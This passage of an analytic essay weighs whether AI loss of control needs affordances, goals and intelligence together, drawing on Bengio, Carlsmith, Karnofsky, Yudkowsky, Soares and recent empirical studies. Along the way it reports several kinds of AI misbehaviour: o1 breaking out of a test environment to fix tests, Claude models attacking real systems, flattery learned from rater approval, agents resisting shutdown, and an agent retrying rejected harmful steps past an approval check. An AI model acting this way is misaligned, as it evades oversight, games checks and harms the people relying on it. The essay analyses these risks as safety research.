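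The argument does not cover errors like these, because the operators can still correct or disconnect the system. The formal 2026 paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. This exclusion is reasonable for a theory of how AI systems escape control, but it means a system could meet the paper's standard of safety and still contribute to a catastrophe.

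An important exception is a predictor used as a guardrail for an AI agent. Even though the predictor has no goals, an honest error could let the agent take the step that puts it beyond human control. The claim that danger requires all three pillars still holds, because the agent has all three, but removing goals from the guardrail would not have been enough to prevent the loss of control.

Feedback from widely used predictions works more slowly. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance last month's police records show 55 incidents in the north and 45 in the south. A predictor trained on the records forecasts more crime in the north, and the police send all their patrols there. The next month's records contain incidents only from the north, and a predictor retrained on them assigns an even higher probability to the north having more crime. This can happen without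 anyone intending it and without the predictor having it as a goal.

Consequence-invariance doesn't fully prevent this feedback loop. Bengio and colleagues don't allow a prediction's effects to influence the training run that produced the predictor, but they allow later observations into the data for the next run. A good predictor might still avoid the mistake if the records also showed where the police had patrolled. It could then work out that they had found no crime in the south because they hadn't looked there. The police could also stop using the forecasts, so the feedback loop is harmful but not yet a loss of control.

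Fornasiere and colleagues mention recommendation algorithms as a warning of how AI can affect public discourse. These are a less clear example of harm without goals, because an algorithm that selects videos to keep people watching scores some outcomes above others. Reversing the sign of its score would make it select the videos people are most likely to turn off. It has wide affordances and a goal but little general intelligence, so it is more like the worm than the predictor.

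The gradual loss of human influence is the most serious challenge to the claim. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the main systems of society to the point of existential catastrophe. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without openly hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Krueger, a source for the three pillars, is a co-author of the paper.

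This might happen with predictors that have no goals, without any AI trying to bring it about. Suppose banks, courts and ministries begin to rely on AI forecasts because they are better than human judgement. They stop training people to make the same judgements, and the experts who could have spotted an error retire. Any bank that went back to human judgement would lose money to its competitors, and any country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Eventually people can't correct the predictors, because nobody understands the decisions well enough, and can't stop using them without causing a collapse.

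People can no longer correct or stop these systems, so they have lost control without a goal-directed AI. If such a scenario is possible, it refutes the claim that loss of control always requires all three pillars. One could exclude it by defining loss of control as only those cases in which an AI pursues goals that people did not choose. That would protect the claim, but it would make premise 1 part of the definition, and removing goals would no longer guarantee that people stay in control.

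It is uncertain how likely the scenario is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people are losing influence. If progress slowed, or if institutions deliberately kept skilled staff, people might adapt in time. Removing goals from AI would probably also help, because much of people's influence comes from their work, and a system that only answers questions leaves them more of that work than an agent does. But competition would still push organisations to rely on the system. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and further research, none of which depends on removing a pillar from any particular AI.

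## Whether three pillars are the right ones

The argument that danger requires all three pillars takes the list for granted, but other researchers have divided agency differently. If another list added a fourth ingredient that danger also required, the three pillars would still be necessary, and designers would have a fourth thing they could remove. A list that omits one of the pillars is a bigger problem for the argument, because it suggests that a system could be dangerous without that pillar.

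### Four other lists

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of AI permanently disempowering humanity by 2070 at about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022. It considers systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research or military strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model covers power, so the system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game.

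Affordances are not on this list, and Carlsmith accepts that a system that can only answer questions may be an agentic planner. But the list describes which systems to worry about, and his three ways of keeping them safe are to control their objectives, capabilities and circumstances. These are close to the three pillars, so the two accounts differ less than their lists do.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, set out to anticipate harms to society, including delayed harms and the concentration of power. Krueger, one of the sources for the three pillars, is a co-author. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

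- underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

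A researcher using a search engine, for example, must choose the queries, read the papers and write the review. A more agentic system can do all of this when given only the topic.

Two of these definitions cover predictors as well as agents. A classifier trained on log likelihood acts as if it had a quantifiable objective, although Bengio and colleagues say it has no preference. A climate model that forecasts the year 2100 meets the definition of long-term planning, although it doesn't plan. The list is therefore poor at separating predictors from agents, but it suits its purpose, since predictors can harm society too. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four characteristics to explain what is new about the risks from agents. Chatbots often do harm through people who act on their outputs, whereas an agent can hack a website directly.

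To help regulators fit their rules to different kinds of agent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (perceiving and affecting the surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks a system can do). A system that can only observe gets 0 for efficacy, and one with slight influence inside a simulation gets 1. The efficacy grade rises by one for each step up in influence, from slight to intermediate to comprehensive. It also rises by one if people carry out the system's outputs in the real world, or by two if the system acts there physically.

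In their examples, a Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the other three when it has tools. The car scores at least as high on everything but generality, yet a system that knows only about driving is unlikely to escape human control. These grades are more useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system than for judging how near it is to loss of control. They also don't record whether people chose the system's goals.

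Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls on governments to prevent full AGI, which the March 2025 version of the essay treats as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Tegmark has given much the same list. Under Aguirre's proposal, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, making them responsible for harm even if they had not been careless, unless they could show that the system was weak, narrow or passive. This resembles the argument of Bengio and colleagues in that a system lacking one of the properties gets milder treatment. But Aguirre warns that pushing any one property very hard tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

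The four lists correspond to the pillars roughly as follows.

| List | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Not listed | Agentic planning | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness |
| Chan and colleagues | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Underspecification, long-term planning |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy, autonomy | Goal complexity | Goal complexity, generality |
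| Aguirre | Autonomy | Autonomy | Intelligence, generality |

### Proposals to change the terms

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that autonomy and goal-directedness don't provide everything people want from a concept of agency. They propose three criteria from the philosophy of action. An agent's actions should be intentional (they come from its beliefs and desires), rational (they follow from its understanding of the world) and explainable (an observer can trace them to those internal states). Active inference, a theory from neurobiology, separates a system's beliefs about the world from its preferences about what it will observe. The system uses both to choose actions that bring about preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty.

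Beliefs correspond fairly well to intelligence, and preferences to goal-directedness. Explainability has no counterpart among the pillars, but danger doesn't require it, because an agent whose actions nobody could explain would be harder to control.

Wilson and colleagues represent affordances with a measure called empowerment, the amount of influence an agent's actions have on what it observes next. They calculate it for a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At first, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese, so the agent has only two options it can tell apart, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it enters an arm, it is stuck there, so its empowerment drops to log₂ 1 = 0. If it visits the cue, all three options lead to different results, and its empowerment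 rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The visit doesn't change the maze, so the agent gains control purely from information. In this small example, intelligence adds to a system's affordances.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that as empowerment rises, governance has to move from external constraints to shaping an agent's preferences. The maze gives little support for this, since they tested no constraints on the agent. If they are right, limits on affordances will become less reliable as systems improve, and governance will depend more on goal-directedness.

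Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, doubt that AI research needs the concept of an agent. They object that definitions vary, borrow heavily from human psychology and rely on properties that are hard to measure. Some formal definitions could include soap bubbles. They call language-model agents "agentic" because these systems give an impression of agency, and reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, so far only living things. They would rather study the dynamics of whole systems.

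Their complaint about measurement applies to the three pillars, because these have no agreed scale. But whether an AI's agency is genuine or only an impression matters little for loss of control, since a system that imitates the pursuit of a goal can still break into a server. The symmetry definition of goal-directedness also doesn't require anything like human desire.

### Candidates for a fourth pillar

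Four properties in these accounts don't obviously belong to a single pillar: a long planning horizon, awareness of one's own situation, autonomy from human approval, and generality.

Bengio and colleagues themselves mention a short planning horizon as a way to make AI safer, alongside narrower knowledge and fewer possible actions. Planning and acting over a long horizon takes competence. Aguirre points out that if each step of a task succeeds 97% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). At the same rate, a 100-step plan would succeed about 5% of the time.

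Dangerous agency also requires an agent to give enough weight to distant results. Suppose that by resisting its operators, an agent would give up one unit of reward now and gain 1,000 units after 100 steps. If the agent's discount factor γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.03 units, and resisting isn't worthwhile. If γ is 0.999, the later reward is worth about 905 units, and resisting is worthwhile. Two agents could therefore agree on all the facts and still choose differently because they discount future rewards at different rates.

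A long horizon therefore combines a high degree of intelligence with a high degree of goal-directedness. It isn't strictly necessary for danger, because an agent might escape human control in only a few steps. Carlsmith doesn't require long-term objectives either. Shortening the horizon still helps, because it makes plans that need coordinated action over time much harder.

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of its own position, such as that it is an AI and that its developers are still training it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats it as a precondition in the argument about power-seeking. Bengio and colleagues describe it as "the confluence of all three traits", because a system must observe its surroundings, keep to its goals and reason about both. This seems too strong, since a predictor could correctly forecast what would happen if its operators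 switched it off and still have no preference about whether they did. Awareness requires information and the ability to interpret it, and a system needs a goal only to exploit that awareness. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction, counting a system as strategically aware only if it uses such knowledge in making plans.

Some awareness of this kind is necessary for deliberate escape, because a system can't plan around an off switch that its model of the world doesn't include. This awareness belongs to the intelligence pillar, but it is a particular piece of knowledge rather than a high degree of intelligence. AlphaGo plays at a superhuman level without it. A designer could in principle remove this knowledge and leave the rest, but a general system can infer a lot about its situation from its inputs. Ignorance can also be dangerous. Claude models, for example, have attacked real systems partly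 because they mistook them for simulated ones.

A system's autonomy from human approval depends on how people set it up. Chan and colleagues avoid using autonomy as a category because it combines several things. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making. An approval requirement limits a system's affordances, because the system can propose anything but carry out only what a person accepts. Freedom from approval isn't a separate condition for danger, because a person might approve harmful steps through inattention or because the system persuaded them.

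Generality is breadth of intelligence, and Bengio and colleagues treat it that way when they discuss narrow agents. An AI would probably need knowledge of many fields to escape, so breadth is closer to being necessary than exceptional skill in any one field. A single score for intelligence hides this difference. Aguirre rates AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as strong in intelligence but not in generality. A designer deciding what to leave out of a system would do better to consider the two separately.

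### A coding agent that needs approval

Suppose a software company uses an agent built on a leading language model. The agent reads the company's code and proposes edits and commands, and a scaffold executes each one only after a programmer approves it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an automated version of this check, in which a scaffold proposes deploying a software patch, a predictor estimates the risks, and the patch goes ahead only if the estimates meet preset safety thresholds. When a programmer does the checking instead, the schemes give roughly these results.

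| Scheme | Verdict on the agent | Effect of the approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Three pillars | High intelligence, a clear goal, limited affordances | Reduces affordances if the programmer notices harmful steps |
| Carlsmith | All three properties, if it outperforms the best people at hacking or engineering | None |
| Chan and colleagues | High on everything except directness of impact | Reduces directness of impact |
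| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | About 2 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality | Reduces autonomy and may reduce efficacy |
| Aguirre | Strong in all three properties | None, if someone can easily switch it off |

The last verdict depends on wording, because Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs complex tasks without significant oversight or "can easily be made to" do so. Removing the approval step may take only a change of settings. If that counted as easy, the agent would be strong in two properties, and its developer would have to register it, pass independent audits and present a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. If the agent were strong in all three, the developer would also need official approval of a safety plan before training the model, and the finished system would need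 an off switch that nobody could remove.

A regulator following Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would be more lenient, because they match the strength of oversight to a system's autonomy. They suggest continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system, for agents at autonomy level 4. The coding agent might reach that level without the approval step, but lighter supervision would be enough with the step in place.

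Both approaches make sense for different decisions. A regulator licensing the model should give the approval step little credit, since customers can remove it. A company that has locked the step in place can give it some, depending on how well the programmer checks. Suppose the programmer misses 5% of harmful steps, and the agent rewrites each rejected step and tries again. If the misses are independent, the chance that a harmful step gets through within 20 attempts is

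1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A system without goals would have no reason to keep trying. The programmer may also become less careful. *The AI Agent Index* predicts that people will trust agents more as agents take on longer and more complex tasks.

Designers would also make different improvements depending on the scheme they used. A designer using the list from Chan and colleagues might give the agent more detailed instructions and shorter tasks. One using the three pillars might improve the review or have a predictor without goals check each step. On Carlsmith's account, approval doesn't change what kind of system this is, so the designer should also work on its objectives.

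Empowerment would be a misleading guide here. Suppose the agent can propose eight edits, four of them harmful. A careful programmer who rejects exactly the harmful ones leaves five distinguishable results (the four good edits and no change), so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A careless programmer who rejects half of all proposals at random reduces it to ½ × log₂ 8 = 1.5 bits. The agent has less empowerment under the careless programmer, even though that programmer lets through half of the harmful edits.

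In 2026 Bengio and colleagues drew a distinction that cuts across the pillars, tracing the danger to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect from a system's outputs. They would put any agency a system needs into code that people can audit. The coding agent's assigned task is explicit, because anyone can read it in the instructions. A goal the model picked up in training would be implicit. It might show only in the combined effect of many edits that each looked harmless, so a programmer who approves them one at a time could easily miss it.

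## Whether high capability brings goals with it

If enough intelligence always brings goals with it, nobody can build a very capable system without goals, however safe such a system would be. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle whether intelligence always brings goals, because it concerns only which goal an intelligent agent has.

### The objection from LessWrong

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, makes the objection in passing when it calls the three-part division a good idea "even if enough intelligence can lead to the other two trivially". The post doesn't defend this remark directly, but its two main complaints about the Scientist AI suggest how one might defend it.

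One complaint is that the design could lead to an AI agent even if it worked. If someone asked the system how to cure cancer, it would return a series of steps, and one of them might be to build an AI agent to work on the problem. An older forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, gives a reason to expect this. The best plan makes the most effective use of its owner's resources, which include the AI itself.

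A system without goals could end up as part of an agent in this way. But the system in the example doesn't prefer that anyone cure cancer. If someone asked for the quickest way to halt cancer research, it would list the steps just as skilfully. The goal comes from the question, and there is no agent until people build one. The example shows that intelligence can bring affordances, because people act on good plans, but it doesn't show that intelligence brings goals.

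The other objection is that a system can't understand the world without acting in it. The post appeals to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Suppose a survey of 100 people finds the following.

| | Sleep badly | Sleep well |
|---|---|---|
| Drink a lot of coffee | 40 | 10 |
| Drink little or none | 10 | 40 |

Banning coffee would reduce the number of bad sleepers from 50 to about 20 if coffee ruins sleep, but would leave it at 50 if people drink coffee because they slept badly. Both explanations fit the survey perfectly, so its figures alone can't show which is right. The post concludes that an AI needs to act to learn causes, and that reinforcement learning, the method Bengio worries about most, is what allows it to.

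A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes come before their effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. An objection in another comment was that a system relying on what people had written about causes would be a "knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist.

An experiment would settle the coffee question, but the predictor doesn't have to run it. If researchers decide by coin toss who drinks coffee and publish the results, the predictor can learn the answer from them. Scientific journals contain many such results. The complaint therefore holds only if a system can't learn enough from experiments other people have chosen. This may be true in new fields where nobody has done the right experiment yet. Even then, the system could identify the most informative experiment and people could run it. Relying on people might slow the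 system down, but it wouldn't give the system a preference about the result.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

This debate predates large language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Its main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone.

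Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step procedures. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers who can separate the two steps can leave out the execution. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle that its makers imagine as an agent trapped in a box, because a tool doesn't want anything and so needs no box.

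Two of the objections Karnofsky considered concern capability. One was that a tool would have to collect data, which is a form of action. Karnofsky answered that it could treat its present data as fixed and explain to people why they should collect more. The other was that advanced AI would come from programs that rewrite themselves, which would inevitably become agents. Karnofsky thought self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool.

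Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that both steps are harder than they sound. The calculation can't consider every possible action, so the program needs clever ways to search. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that one position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that outdid them would have to be able to do original research and write its own code. Yudkowsky expected such a tool to resemble an agent internally much more than their outward behaviour suggests.

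Explaining the tool's plans is difficult too. If it recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check why it should work. Its programmers might then reward it for plans that users understand. But this would make users' beliefs part of what the tool optimises, so it would select its words for their effect on people. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool's answer is that death is certain, and the patient despairs and dies. This outcome meets the request, because the disease is gone at no cost.

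This objection is strong against a tool that selects explanations by their results, but weaker against one that reports probabilities and gets no credit for what readers do with them. Karnofsky's proposal requires the calculation to be separate from the execution and free of any hidden preference. In 2012 it was natural to think that programmers could check for such a preference by reading the code. They can still separate a neural network from the scaffold that carries out its outputs, but nobody wrote the network's weights line by line, so if training has put a preference there, there may be no instruction to delete.

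### Actions that improve learning

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will outperform tools at thinking as well as at acting, and makes a separate argument from commercial pressure. Some of Gwern's examples of useful actions happen inside the network, which can concentrate on some parts of its input and ignore others. A training program can also choose which examples to learn from, and a larger system can choose its own design, consult a database or run experiments.

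A medical trial shows how much such choices can help. Suppose researchers want to compare two treatments. The results of the first have a standard deviation of 1 and those of the second a standard deviation of 3. If they give each treatment to 50 patients, the variance of the estimated difference is

1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20.

A program that notices the difference in spread could assign 25 patients to the first treatment and 75 to the second, which reduces the variance to

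1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16.

With equal groups, the researchers would need 125 patients to do as well.

The program in this example chooses actions, but by the symmetry definition of goal-directedness, it has no goal concerning which treatment turns out better. If we swapped the value of the two results, it would assign the patients in the same way. Gwern uses "agency" more broadly, so that even a network's choice of which words to attend to counts as an action. A system may need a lot of agency in that sense to be intelligent, but it may not need goals about what happens in the world.

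This separation no longer holds if the program can also improve its estimates by changing what it measures, for instance by advising the hospital to turn away unusual patients. It would then favour a hospital with uniform patients, much as a forecaster that minimises its errors over a month may prefer a shop with predictable sales.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. As Gwern says, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to act. The proof gives people a reason to replace a tool with an agent, but it doesn't show that a tool will become an agent as it improves.

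In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative to a single powerful agent, in which advanced AI consists of many services that each do a limited task. Some of the services develop new ones, so together they could do anything that a general AI could. This requires that the services can stay limited while the collection becomes very capable. So far the leading models have become generalists, though scaffolds often use them for one small task at a time. Drexler didn't mean to dismiss the danger of agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler says that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

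### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, connects capability and goals more directly in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

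Long projects in the real world repeatedly run into unexpected obstacles. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target. Soares regards this as almost a tautology, and thinks early language models were bad at long tasks for the same reason they didn't seem to want much.

Soares adds, admitting that he argues for this even less, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they came to want good food, warmth and admiring friends, and later invented contraception. An AI might similarly acquire a mix of goals that went together with success in training. By the time people noticed, it would be very good at overcoming obstacles, including attempts to shut it down.

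*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the claim that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

Soares's first claim is hard to dispute for a system that carries out a long project by itself, but it leaves open which part of the system has the target. Suppose a scaffold calls a predictor a thousand times, each time for the next step most likely to get a bridge finished. The combined system will keep working toward the bridge whatever goes wrong. If an engineer changes "bridge" to "tunnel" in the scaffold, the system will work just as persistently on a tunnel with the same predictor. The predictor can therefore help with long tasks without having a target of its own.

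To conclude that the system will resist correction, we also need to assume that people can't easily change its target. This is plausible when training has fixed the target in a network's weights, but less plausible when the target is a word in a file. Even with the target in a file, the combination of predictor and scaffold isn't automatically safe. The predictor might correctly predict that the bridge is most likely to get finished if nobody can interrupt the scaffold, and a scaffold that simply carries out the best step would then act to prevent interruptions.

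One reviewer of Soares's post described three ways to avoid disaster even if the correlation holds. An AI could have a stronger desire to act with integrity. Its desire to finish a task could take a form that never makes turning against people look attractive. Or people could stay involved in long tasks instead of building AIs that accomplish them alone. The first two leave the AI with goals and try to make them safe. The third is closest to what Bengio proposes.

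### What coherence arguments establish

Another argument for the link between capability and goals starts from what an agent loses by having inconsistent preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines a digital assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings, so it ends up paying $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered.

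According to some theorems, an agent that avoids every loss of this kind acts as if it maximised an expected utility. A very intelligent AI would presumably notice and remove its inconsistencies. From this, some people inferred that it would end up pursuing goals, with the dangers that follow.

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed that inference. As Grace reconstructs the objection, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that only twitches. We can assign a utility of 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else:

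U(h, a) = 1 if the robot does a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot maximises this function perfectly but never pursues anything, so being coherent doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense. To infer goals from coherence, we also have to assume that the system has preferences about outcomes in the world, which the theorems don't prove.

Grace accepts the logic but thinks it leaves out probability, because coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without making it certain. Whether a system is coherent also depends on what is going on inside it. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. Similarly, an AI with conflicting preferences has a reason to resolve them,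 and will usually then waste less in pursuing what it already wanted.

Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Coherence arguments also don't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences. A weather-forecasting system that gives a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of no rain is inconsistent, because the two add up to 110%. Changing them to about 64% and 36% would fix the inconsistency without giving the system any preference about the weather. If Grace is right, coherence can sharpen a system's existing preferences but can't give it its first one.

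### Imitation, reward and inner search

Training is the most obvious source of goals in a neural network. The network might learn to imitate people who have goals, receive rewards for bringing about certain outcomes, or develop its own search process even though its developers trained it only to predict.

In the September 2026 post about why agents misbehave, Bengio points out that people with goals wrote the text that language models learn from, and that the patterns in this text carry those goals. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing. Gwern had considered the danger of planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text, turned out to be good at playing the role of an agent. A goal that comes with a role may last only as long as the role does, since the same model can continue a story about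 a loyal servant or a treacherous one.

Rewards can instil a goal more directly, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned them. That goal may not be the one the developers intended. One of Bengio's examples is flattery: human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval learns to please them, even when the truth would serve them better. Rewards can also lead to instrumental goals such as staying in operation, and Bengio thinks imitation may reinforce these goals.

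Training searches for a network that does well at a task, and the network it finds may itself search for good answers according to its own objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this possibility widely known in 2019 and called such a network a mesa-optimiser. For instance, a network trained on mazes whose exits were all green might learn to look for green things. It would perform perfectly until it encountered a maze with a green wall and a red exit.

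A general predictor may well need to search. To forecast a chess grandmaster's next move, it has to work out which moves are good. But it can search for the move the grandmaster will play without searching for the forecast that would have the best effect on its audience. Only the second search would make it an agent with a goal. The question is whether training that rewards only accuracy would ever turn the first kind of search into the second.

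Bengio and colleagues argued in 2026 that high capability is unlikely to bring goals with it if the training is consequence-invariant. They reasoned that predictors whose errors are coordinated enough to cause serious harm are rare among all possible predictors, and that training would not directly favor them. The argument is theoretical and rests on assumptions about how training works, not on observations of a trained system.

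### Preferences that grow more consistent with scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model preferred. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

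Preferences are inconsistent if they are circular, as when a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot. If each of the three choices were made by coin toss, the preferences would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time.

The researchers also fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, utilities vary randomly from one question to the next, and the probability of preferring x to y is

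P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The larger the language model, the better such utilities predicted its choices.

The researchers also ran tests closer to behaviour. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to value a situation by where it was likely to lead, but this effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, but also to future changes in their own values.

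Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues say the model might deny such a preference if asked directly.

This is fairly strong evidence that more capable models give more consistent answers about what they prefer. It is weaker evidence that capability brings goals, because choosing "A" in a questionnaire changes nothing in the world. A model that predicts what a certain kind of person would say will also give consistent answers if its picture of that person is consistent. Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, and the researchers suspect this is because they learned from much the same text. If so, the result is mainly evidence about imitation. But many of these models had also been through instruction tuning or reinforcement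 learning, and the experiment can't separate the effects of that training from the effects of the text.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Ideally, researchers would measure a model that has only learned to predict text, apply reinforcement learning and measure it again. Even this wouldn't completely separate the effects of imitation and reward, because reinforcement learning starts from the model that imitation produced. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), some researchers have found that reinforcement learning adds new abilities, while others have found that it mostly sharpens what the original model already did. The paper proves that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, improving much on the original model can take exponentially many trials in the worst case.

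A simple calculation shows what sharpening could mean for goals. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best policy under the usual penalty is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that a model originally evades its operators in 2% of cases, and that by doing so it earns one more unit of reward than it would by cooperating. If β is 0.2, evasion becomes exp(5), or about 148, times more likely relative to cooperation. The new probability is

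(0.02 × 148) / (0.02 × 148 + 0.98) ≈ 75%.

If the original model evaded its operators only once in a billion cases, the same training would raise this to about 150 in a billion. In the first example, the model would have learned the behaviour by imitation, and reward would have made it common. An experimenter who saw only the final model couldn't tell how much imitation and reward had each contributed.

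Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 points in its training, which was possible because the model's developers had released intermediate versions. The model's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The researchers gave each version the same 76 tasks on topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning of this kind.

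| Version of the model | Answers with instrumental reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 800 of reinforcement learning | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

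The rate of instrumental reasoning began to rise before reinforcement learning started, but by the end it was below its starting point. Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started to. In preliminary results for a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Openly harmful language in the tasks didn't explain the pattern.

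These results count against the idea that rewards of every kind steadily make a model more inclined to seek power. They are weaker evidence about agents, because staying switched on does little to help a model earn rewards for correct sums. The judging was also uncertain, since a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. Models often reason for longer as this kind of training continues, so some later answers may have been cut off before the model reached a decision.

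The first version Alparslan and colleagues tested had already learned from example answers, so they didn't compare a model trained only to predict text with a later version trained with rewards. Their experiment shows how later stages of training changed an existing tendency, but not where that tendency came from.

### Failures without a consistent goal

If greater capability made AIs pursue the wrong goals more consistently, we would expect their mistakes to become more consistent too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by dividing errors into two parts:

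error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

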